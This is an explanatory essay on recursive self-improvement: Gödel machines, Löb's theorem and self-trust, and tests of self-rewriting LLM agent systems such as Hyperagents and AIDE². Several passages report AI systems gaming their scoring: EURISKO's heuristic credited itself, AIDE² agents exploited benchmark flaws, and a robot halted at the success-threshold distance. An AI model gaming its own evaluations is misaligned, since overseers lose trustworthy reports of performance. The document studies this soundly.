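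Recursive improvement depends more on whether an unchanging brain limits how fast culture can improve. In Henrich's model, adding people is one way around such a limit. But when β is 1, each tenfold increase in the group raises the gain per generation by the same 2.3 points, so the group has to keep multiplying for improvement to keep accelerating. Discoveries may also take more effort as the easy ones run out.

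### Do better judges improve faster?

A swap test for people would compare two groups who start out equally good at a new kind of judgment, where only one group has had earlier training in how to think. Both groups would get the same practice, and researchers would measure which improved faster. None of the training experiments above did this, but some of their results are relevant.

The benefit of playing Morewedge's game shrank by about a quarter after people left the laboratory, in both experiments. It should have grown if they had used their better judgment to find and correct more of their own biases. In the forecasting tournament, trained and untrained people both improved during the year, and the trained group kept its lead but did not clearly widen it. Forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers with the same training.

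Reading is a more promising case. A child who reads well can learn new words from books, and those words make the next book easier. In 1986 the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that good readers should therefore pull further ahead of poor ones. A 2014 review by Maximilian Pfost and colleagues found no general tendency for the gap to widen. It grew in some studies and stayed the same or narrowed in others. Schools give weak readers extra help, which could hide the effect, and good readers eventually have less left to learn about reading itself.

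People can become better learners, much as Harlow's monkeys did, and learning to read must be one of the largest such improvements. But there is little evidence that an individual's gains keep growing from one round to the next.

### Engelbart's tools for building tools

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart tried to produce that kind of growth deliberately. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system that he could improve. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. He planned for a team to build computer tools for its own work and then use them to build better ones, a process he called bootstrapping.

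The team built a working hypertext system, in which documents link to one another. In 1968 Engelbart showed it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, along with the mouse and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from Engelbart's work. Hanson says that one type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. A set of tools that strongly aid one another can improve quickly together, and he thinks Engelbart came closer than anyone else he knew of to deliberately building such a set. Yet the tools don't seem to have made Engelbart's team hugely productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community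 of builders and users. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even after seeing a demonstration of modern software.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on how quickly a team can use its output in further work, and on whether each gain makes the next one easier. In his view, Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The tools helped people write, find and share things, but people still designed with brains that the tools had not changed.

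Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If tools make a fraction *f* of the work *g* times faster, the team's overall speed rises by a factor of

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*g*)

If *f*, the share of the team's working time that better tools can shorten, is 0.2, doubling the speed of that part makes the team 11 per cent faster. Even instant tools would make it only 25 per cent faster, however many rounds of improvement the team goes through. If *f* is 0.8, the limit is five times the original speed. Someone who agrees with Henrich might expect a high *f*, because notation and method change what a brain has to do, but nobody measured it for Engelbart's team.

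Both explanations fit what happened, and so does the loss of funding. Hanson's implies that a much larger community with the same tools would have improved them faster, while Yudkowsky's implies that it would still have been limited by its members' brains. Millions of programmers now use descendants of Engelbart's tools to write software, but they also have far faster computers and decades of other people's code, so their progress can't show which explanation is right. A swap test could at least have shown whether bootstrapping worked on a small scale, by giving two similar teams the same amount of time to build the next tool, one with an early version of Engelbart's system and the other with a later one.

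## Accepting a change to oneself by proof

Engelbart's team could try a new tool and go back to the old one if it slowed them down. A program that replaces the part of itself that makes choices may not be able to go back, because the new part would make that choice. The old part therefore has to evaluate the change beforehand, and if it does this badly, its replacement may be even worse at evaluating changes. The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), guards against this by requiring a proof before it makes a change. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work also helps explain why such proofs are hard to get.

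### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two parts. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself, in these steps:

1. Start from axioms, which are statements the machine takes to be true. They describe what each hardware instruction does, the machine's own starting code, how rewards and costs add up, and whatever the designer knows about the environment.
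2. Run many small programs that each write some new code and try to build a proof about it. Every line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the machine can't produce an invalid proof.
3. Check whether the last line says that switching to the new code at a certain time *t* is better than not switching. Schmidhuber calls this a target theorem.
4. If it does, and *t* hasn't passed, hand control to the new code, which may rewrite the solver, the searcher or both. Otherwise, keep searching.

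A program can contain a full description of itself. Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own code.

If *u* is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, the target theorem has the form

*u*(switch at *t*) > *u*(don't switch at *t*)

If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its present code, which continues to search for other changes. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. It finds new code that would earn 12 an hour, or 12,000 in total, but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find a way to earn 20 an hour after another 100 hours, waiting would earn 1,000 + 18,000 = 19,000, so the machine should not switch. Code that earns 12 an hour and keeps the searcher would earn 1,200 + 18,000 = 19,200, so the machine should switch to that.

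However, the machine has to prove this before its searcher's future results are available. Schmidhuber points out that it needn't calculate either total, only show which is larger. He thinks it may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment the change takes.

Finding the proof can take a very long time. In Schmidhuber's starting design, longer proof-writing programs get a smaller share of the search time. With 10 possible instructions, a program of eight instructions gets about one part in 100 million, so if it needs one second to write its proof, the search takes roughly three years. The machine could later find a proof that justifies a better search method. Until then, it relies on its designer's choice of how long to deliberate and by what method.

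### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that if the axioms are consistent, any change the machine makes is better than waiting for its searcher to find an alternative. This follows because the value of not switching already includes anything the current searcher might find later. The value of switching likewise includes any further changes the new code would make, so a single proof covers the effects on all later changes. The designer doesn't need to add a third loop to improve the second, or a fourth to improve the third.

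"Globally optimal" has a narrower meaning here than it may suggest. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new code is the best possible program, and the machine could run its original solver for its whole lifetime without violating the theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a computer could list the axioms. The machine must therefore pass over good changes whose value it can't prove, and with limited time it will also miss those with very long proofs.

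The axioms can also be consistent but false, in which case a valid proof can reach a false conclusion. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly objects that a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because it has to start from assumed probabilities that are to some extent arbitrary. This objection seems right for predictions about the world. It matters less for a proof that two pieces of code always give the same output, because that depends only on the code and the hardware.

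### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Checking everything the new code will do isn't a practical alternative. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Vinge's principle is that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less capable agent can't predict a more capable one's exact actions. The less capable agent can still predict results. As a chess program improves, an observer becomes more confident that it will win, even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

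A reader of the Arbital page objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but in practice this would take far too long to be useful. A machine that worked through all of a successor's decisions in advance would already have done the successor's thinking, and would have little reason to build it.

The machine must therefore trust the successor on general grounds, as Deep Blue's programmers trusted their program. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that they didn't foresee its moves but understood how it searched, so they had good reason to think its moves would tend to win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers could check that the drone's software obeys certain rules of engagement. Checking the general's software is a different problem, because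 much of its value would lie in strategies nobody had thought of.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting a successor in this general way. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, treat this difficulty as part of the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent later versions of itself.

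Suppose an agent acts only when a formal system *T*, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, proves that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. The natural argument is that the successor will do only what *T* proves safe, that whatever *T* proves is true, and so that whatever the successor does will be safe. If □*P* means "*T* proves *P*", the middle step requires *T* to prove

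□*P* → *P*

for every statement *P* of the form "this action is safe". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Gödel's methods produce a sentence *L* that *T* can prove equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", or □*L* → *P*.
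2. If *T* proved *L*, it could also prove that it had done so, and the two together would give *P*. *T* can follow this argument itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. Now suppose *T* also proves □*P* → *P*. Combining this with step 2 gives □*L* → *P*.
4. That is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
5. *T* can then prove □*L*, and from step 3 it gets *P*.

These steps work whether or not *P* is true, so if *T* could prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, it could prove any statement, even a false one such as 0 = 1. A consistent *T* therefore can't prove that its proofs are all trustworthy. When *P* is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

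The agent could instead prove in advance that each action the successor might take is safe, but Vinge's principle implies that such detailed checking is impractical. It could also give the successor a weaker system that *T* can prove trustworthy, but the successor would then need an even weaker system for its own successor. An agent that starts with ten systems, each able to prove only the next one trustworthy, can approve nine successors this way before the systems run out.

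Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, concludes that for one theoretical kind of intelligence, under idealised assumptions, a machine can't create a more intelligent one without outside help. Alexander compares this with a proposed biological law that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever.

The forum comment *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* makes clear that this way of arguing can't approve even an exact copy of the agent. That is a more serious obstacle than being unable to prove some changes safe, since a designer might happily give up those changes.

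The Gödel machine has the same problem, which complicates even Schmidhuber's example of doubling the searcher's speed. A faster searcher will reach its next rewrite sooner, but that helps only if the rewrite is good. The machine can show that its searcher will have proved the rewrite useful, but it generally can't show that what the searcher proves is true. It may find another argument in a particular case. The optimality theorem still holds, but it may apply to few changes.

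The problem also arises outside systems for proving theorems in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they can express sentences like *L*. Many models in game theory and computer science use these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### Partial ways round it

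Löb's theorem causes trouble only with proofs the agent hasn't seen. Given a complete proof of *P*, the agent can check each line and conclude *P* without trusting *T* in general. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) therefore suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The gains could still be large, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but the proof checker would never improve.

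Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set strength. However, one of these constructions runs into what Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but has no deadline. Today it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

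Another construction from 2013 avoids the paradox, according to a list of open problems also titled *Vingean Reflection*. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment. Researchers say such agents "tile", because the same design repeats from one agent to the next. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) then showed that one suitable environment is a causal graph, a network of causes and effects, with a particular structure.

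### Trusting one's later probabilities

An agent could also settle for being fairly sure. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The five steps above require □*P* → *P* to be certain, but a mover can think her measurements are right nine times out of ten without contradicting herself.

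In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60 per cent. Simple computer programs trade the shares, and the method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An efficient program that could detect a persistent error in the prices could keep profiting from it, so such errors must eventually disappear.

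One consequence is a kind of self-trust. Let P*ₙ*(*φ*) be the probability the method gives to statement *φ* on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. In simplified form,

P*ₙ*(*φ* | P*ₘ*(*φ*) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows". Suppose the method now gives a probability of 50 per cent to some distant digit of π being even. If it supposes that on day 1,000 it will give more than 90 per cent, it should already give about 90 per cent or more on that supposition, without knowing what calculation will change its estimate. This is general trust of the sort that Vinge's principle calls for. (The exact theorem slightly blurs the condition "greater than *p*", which keeps out paradoxes such as a statement that says its own probability is below a half.)

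But the guarantee sets no limit on how long the error takes to become small, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Demski and colleagues note that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything. The self-trust is also about beliefs, so it doesn't show that a later version will act well or keep the same goals.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers another approach, a program that estimates quantities from arguments that later arguments may overturn. Such a program would trust itself if learning that a good argument exists changed its estimate as much as seeing the argument would. The paper calls this plausible and doesn't treat Löb's theorem as an obstacle, but it doesn't prove that such a program is possible.

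### A result about agents that weigh up rewards

Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected reward never strictly prefers to rewrite its own later choices. A rewrite would force a particular action in some later situation. If the agent expects its later self to pick the best action there, it can't expect to gain by forcing one, even if it doesn't yet know which action is best.

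One assumption is that the agent's choices at different times are coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, without remembering the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is a chance *q* that its other press is red, it expects $10(1 − *q*) from green and $5*q* from red, so it presses red whenever *q* is above two-thirds. An agent that is confident it will press red can therefore keep choosing red and get $5, when it could get $10 by rewriting itself to choose green.

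The most realistic version of the result also assumes that each rewrite changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it nearly violates Vinge's principle.

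The result is more useful for keeping a way of choosing stable than for improving it. An agent in this model already takes whichever action looks best, and its thinking takes no time or resources, so it does not need to become faster or better informed, which are the changes that would make self-improvement worthwhile.

### Systems that rely on evidence

A program that accepts a new version because it scored higher on a test doesn't have to prove □*P* → *P*, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from improving. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) find that current self-improving systems rely on statistical estimates and outside benchmarks instead of proof. They also prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement, but a system doesn't need an answer in every case.

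MIRI's researchers didn't claim that advanced AI systems would work by proving theorems. One of them wrote, in a reply on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that such systems needn't resemble theorem provers any more than people do. MIRI's research agenda says that an agent might still want something close to formal proof for its most dangerous changes, as engineers sometimes do for autopilot software.

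A small risk in each change can add up over many changes. If each accepted change has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing serious hidden harm, the chance that at least one of 100 changes does so is 63 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of making 1,000 changes without such harm, the risk per change must be no more than about one in 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a test is that reliable, someone would have to examine about 300,000 changes it had accepted and find no serious harm in any of them. A system that keeps its old versions can tolerate more mistakes, as long as it notices the harm and can still switch back.

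Vinge's principle applies to these systems too. Testers can't try a more capable successor in every situation it will meet, so they have to infer from the tests how it will behave elsewhere. Proof can still help with narrower questions. A programmer can prove that a faster subroutine always gives the same answers as the old one without proving that the whole system's future reasoning is sound. The programmer can then run both to measure the time saved.

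## Self-rewriting programs and whether they become better improvers

Programs that rewrite their own code have mostly relied on tests rather than the kind of proof a Gödel machine needs. The system keeps a changed version if it scores higher. Few researchers have used a swap test to check whether the program has also become better at producing changes.

### EURISKO

In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics by altering its existing concepts and following up whatever looked interesting. It chose what to try using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. Starting from simple ideas about sets, AM arrived at multiplication and prime numbers. Its discoveries then dwindled, and Lenat thought this was because its heuristics suited sets better than the number theory it had reached.

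His next program, EURISKO, could change its heuristics too. It stored them in the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could alter or combine others, and it rated each by how useful its results had been. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, where players design fleets within a fixed budget. EURISKO simulated battles, changed its designs and won with a strange fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships. The organisers changed the rules for the next year, and it won again. But Lenat had regularly gone through its results and thrown out bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

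Letting the program rate its own heuristics also caused trouble. One heuristic got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of heuristics credited with valuable discoveries.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why heuristics were harder to change than mathematical concepts. AM's concepts were short pieces of code, and a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes mostly produced nonsense. They had low evolvability, much like a gene in which hardly any mutation helps. EURISKO split each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which made useful changes more likely, but it still ran out of them. Lenat decided that programs needed far more ordinary knowledge about the world and began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky later compared EURISKO to a nuclear reactor below the critical point, because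 each improvement led to too few others. Lenat didn't publish the program, so other researchers couldn't test either explanation.

### Propose, test and keep

Language models supply much of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked. They have trained on huge amounts of text and code, so the changes they suggest to a program usually make sense. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, describe the systems built on them as repeating three operations. If *A*ₜ is the whole system in round *t*, then

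*A*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*A*ₜ, *F*(*P*(*A*ₜ)))

Here *P* proposes a changed version, *F* tests it and *R* selects what to keep. Most of these systems improve an agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model and lets it use tools such as a command line. To propose a change, a language model reads the agent's code and records of its failures, then edits the code. The system then scores the edited agent on a set of tasks.

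Self-rewriting programs that use a language model propose changes with foresight, then select which to keep by something close to natural selection. A mutation in *E. coli* is no more likely because the cell needs it, whereas a language model can read an error message and predict which edit will fix it. Its predictions are often wrong, so much of the improvement still depends on testing the edits.

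Many systems keep an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them, so that the versions form a branching tree. In *Hyperagents*, a version's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − *m*))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is its score, *m* is the average of the three best scores and *n* is the number of working versions already made from it. Suppose *m* is 0.60. A version that scores 0.60 and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.45 and has none gets 0.18. The system is therefore more likely to build on the worse version, because nobody knows yet where it leads.

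An archive also makes it easier to get past a bad first step. In the two-mutation example, carriers of the harmful mutation A had to survive against fitter competitors until B appeared. A program in an archive doesn't have to compete to stay there, so a change that is useful only in combination with another can be kept until the other is found. Robots benefit less from an archive because, as Luo and colleagues point out, restoring a robot's old software doesn't repair an object it has damaged.

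*Hyperagents* tested a version of its system without an archive, and it made little progress. But in that version, each new program replaced the last one even if it was worse. The test therefore removed selection along with the archive, so it can't show how much branching improves on keeping only the best version.

Some newer systems also combine lineages, somewhat as sexual reproduction does. Zhou and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine compares how agents from two lineages handled the same task and uses the comparison to guide an edit.

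### From the Darwin Gödel Machine to Hyperagents

Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It starts with one coding agent, which edits its own code and adds the versions that work to an archive. Over 80 rounds, its score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the exercises may also get better at editing itself.

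An agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code, because that takes programming skill. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed step, designed by people for coding, that turns the test results into instructions for what the agent should change.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and a partly different team made that step editable. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both agents. In the first, simple hyperagent, the task agent passed the problem to a language model and returned the answer, and the meta agent's main instruction was to modify any part of the code. The hyperagent's score on Polyglot rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

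The team then had hyperagents work on two other kinds of task for 100 rounds. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 0.710 over five runs, compared with 0.630 for a human-designed reviewing program. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 in its original form. After the researchers adapted its instructions by hand, it scored 0.590, which was not significantly worse than the hyperagents' score.

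The other task was to write reward functions, which determine what a simulated four-legged robot learns. Agents practised on walking forward and were tested on getting the robot's body as high as possible. Directly rewarding height teaches the robot to stand tall and scores 0.348. The hyperagents scored 0.372, usually with rewards that taught the robot to jump, which requires crouching first.

The hyperagents also changed how they made changes. They added code to track scores across versions and a memory to store conclusions about what had worked. In one entry, they wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced, and suggested combining the two. The next attempt was too lenient and accepted 94 per cent of papers. They recorded that too, and the following edit set stricter rules for rejection.

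### Separating the improver from what it improves

When a self-rewriting program's scores rise, the later improver may be better, or the later program may simply be easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain why a single run often can't settle this. Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the average gain when improver *I* works on system *s* with a set budget. A later improver *I*′ is better at improving *s* than an earlier one if

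*g*(*s*, *I*′) > *g*(*s*, *I*)

In an ordinary run, each improver works only on the system from its own round, so two improvers are never compared on the same system. Suppose any improver would gain 0.1 on system A and 0.8 on system B. If the early improver worked on A and the late one on B, the late one would look eight times as good, even though the two are equally good. This can happen even if A and B start with the same score.

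A swap test provides the missing comparison because both improvers start from the same system. The tasks used for scoring should not have been used to choose the changes. The result may hold only for that starting system, so it is better to test several.

Another common experiment compares a whole run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. *Hyperagents* reports this comparison for predicting paper decisions, where median accuracy was 0.710 when the meta agent could change and 0.0 when it was fixed. This is good evidence that letting the improver change helped over a whole run. But the two runs soon had different programs to work on, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the early and late improvers.

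The team also ran what amounts to a swap test. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs and gave them a new kind of task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each improver had 50 rounds, during which it couldn't change itself. These are the gains on the test problems:

| Moved from the earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
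| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues objected that the transfer moved the task agent along with the improver, so either could have caused the gain. The November revision of *Hyperagents* answers this objection by testing the improver alone. Starting from the same agent, the later improver did far better than the original in every run.

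The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its grades in the required format, regardless of its language model's mathematical ability. There are four possible grades, so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.25. Once an improver fixes the format, much of the remaining gain could come from the language model's existing ability. Reliably finding such a fix is useful, but the test may mostly measure that one skill. In one run, the original improver gained 0.56 when it started from a transferred task agent.

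A fairer comparison would start with an agent that already answers properly. The team did test a transferred improver in one run that started from ProofAutoGrader, a grading program designed by people. The score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 over 200 rounds. They didn't report a run with the original improver from the same starting point, so we don't know whether the original would have gained less.

In a longer test, hyperagents with the earlier experience reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inexperienced group may have caught up by developing similar methods, since both groups could keep changing their improvers this time, or both may have been near the limit of what the language model could do. If gains in the improver had compounded, the experienced group's lead should have grown, unless such a limit hid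 the effect.

### AIDE² and its ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system their company, Weco AI, designed to improve an agent whose job is to improve code. This inner agent receives some code and a score to raise, such as a model's accuracy, and tries edits until it has spent a fixed amount of money. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent. The system grades each new inner agent by how well its solutions do on hidden data, averaged over many tasks, and keeps it if its grade is the best so far.

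In an eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites isn't strong evidence by itself. Chen and colleagues calculate what would happen if no proposal were any better than the original and random error alone determined the grades. The first proposal would have a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the next a one-in-three chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number accepted is

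1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Under those assumptions, seven or more proposals would be accepted about 11 per cent of the time. Some of Weco's proposals crashed and received no grade, which makes chance a slightly less likely explanation. The highest-graded of 100 equally good agents would also score about 2.5 standard deviations above the first, so random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 could produce the whole rise in the grade.

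The results on tasks outside the run are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a weather-forecasting model. It beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat the agent built by engineers. On the weather model, it found the same family of improvements in all three attempts, while the other two agents each found something comparable at most once.

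The final agent divides its effort among five strategies and periodically tries a new strategy on its best solution. It also gives the language model short summaries instead of the full history, which made the typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. One rule for avoiding lucky high scores never affected which solution the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring program that crashed on every case if a single case failed. The repair may have raised the agent's grade without making its solutions better, though it can't explain the gains on outside benchmarks.

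The agent also became less likely to exploit flaws in a score, which researchers call reward hacking. In 38 tests of speeding up code for graphics processors, the starting agent did this in 21 (55 per cent), the improved agent in 12 (32 per cent) and the engineers' agent in 15 (39 per cent). The improvement over the starting agent is therefore more convincing than the lead of three tests over the engineers' agent.

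In the main run of AIDE², the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite. The agent being improved changed seven times, but the engineers' agent stayed the same, so the run couldn't show whether improved agents make better improvers.

Srikanth and colleagues examined this in what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had either a copy of it or the engineers' agent act as the outer agent that improves it. Each outer agent had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with the copy and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The copy got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the results varied so much between runs that the researchers call the test inconclusive.

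Nobody used the original starting agent as the outer agent, so the improved agent may have become a much better improver than it without the test revealing this. Testing the starting agent in that role would be the natural next experiment, but it would take a lot of computation. The ignition test required about 300 rewrites, which would take 24 days if run one at a time at the main run's pace.

### How often researchers run the right test

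Chen and colleagues searched for studies that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it, and found 90 that described their own working systems this way. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of the 26 reported a related comparison. Only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets. Three more used the same starting point but didn't state that the budgets matched, seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one over a whole run, and nine made some other comparison.

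Three studies give some support to the idea that improvers can improve. Tan and colleagues made two copies of a system called MetaRSI. Their updated improver raised one copy's score by 7.2 points, while the original improver raised the other's by 4.9. Zelikman and colleagues wrote STOP, a program that improves code, including its own. Its later versions were better improvers with the language model GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Yuan and colleagues found that a learned procedure for updating an agent's skills did better than the initial procedure when both started from the same skill.

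Lee and colleagues also found a gain in their system, MASS, but the evidence is weaker. The same model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and one of the two outside judges had written the synthetic tasks. Scores were flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

Two of the studies without clearly matched budgets come closest to testing for compounding, because they compared improvers from successive rounds. Ishibashi and colleagues applied improvers from three rounds to the same model, and another team compared improvers from five. Both teams found that their process improved results, but that alone doesn't show compounding, and larger budgets might explain some of the improvement.

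A language model helped with the first reading of the studies and made many mistakes. In a sample of 30 studies, the model and the human coder disagreed 177 times, and a third reader sided with the human 174 times. The figures on improvers are more reliable than this suggests, because a person checked those comparisons separately. The search also missed studies that don't use the phrase it looked for, but in a separate set of 20 well-known studies, eight claimed a better improver and only STOP had run a swap test from identical starting material. Only 20 of the 90 studies reported two or more full runs with proper tests at the end, so a single lucky run could explain some of the other results.

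### What stays fixed

Even the most flexible of these systems changes only some of its parts:

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE², main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that does the tasks | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Agent that writes the edits | Changes, but follows a fixed instruction step | Changes | Fixed |
| Rule for choosing which version to edit | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |
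| Language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, apart from the repaired scoring program |

The *Hyperagents* team did not let the program change how it was scored, partly for safety and partly because a program that can edit its own score can easily raise it. A program can also exploit scoring that it cannot edit. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics experiment in which the system accepted changes that had passed several tests, yet never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test counted any position within a certain distance of the target as a success, and the robot learned to stop at exactly that distance.

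Repeated testing on the same tasks can also exaggerate progress. The Mendel Gödel Machine's accuracy rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the 60 tasks it used to choose versions, and by 10.0 and 13.3 points on two separate sets of programming tasks. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why a rising score on the tasks used for selection is weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

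Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluator change. It checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference, such as labels supplied by people. Their program for writing mathematical proofs beat one designed by people when the judging panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, their program scored 4.03 and the human-designed one scored 4.08.

The unchanged language model is probably the main limit on these systems. It supplies the foresight for each edit, much as unchanged brains did for Engelbart's team, and better code around it can only help it use the ability it already has. STOP's failure with weaker models is consistent with this. The language model in AIDE²'s outer agent also stayed the same, so its proposals could improve only through better information about earlier attempts.

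Some systems do change the model itself. Zhou and colleagues describe SEAL, in which a language model writes material for its own further training. It learns to write better material because it is rewarded based on how well it performs on tasks after retraining. People still choose the training method and the tasks that supply the reward.

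## The argument for an intelligence explosion

No self-rewriting program has clearly made gains that grow from round to round. The argument that machines will eventually make such gains is older than any of these programs, and it doesn't depend on a particular design.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that an "explosion" would begin once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. His better-known version, from 1965, goes like this:

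1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps show only that the machine would design better than any person. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why it could also design something better than itself. If people designed the machine, then a better designer than people could design a better machine. This argument works if the machine is a better designer than whoever designed it. But Good compared the machine with individuals, and it could be a better designer than each of the thousands of people who may have worked on it without being better than all of them together.

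Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but his argument is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

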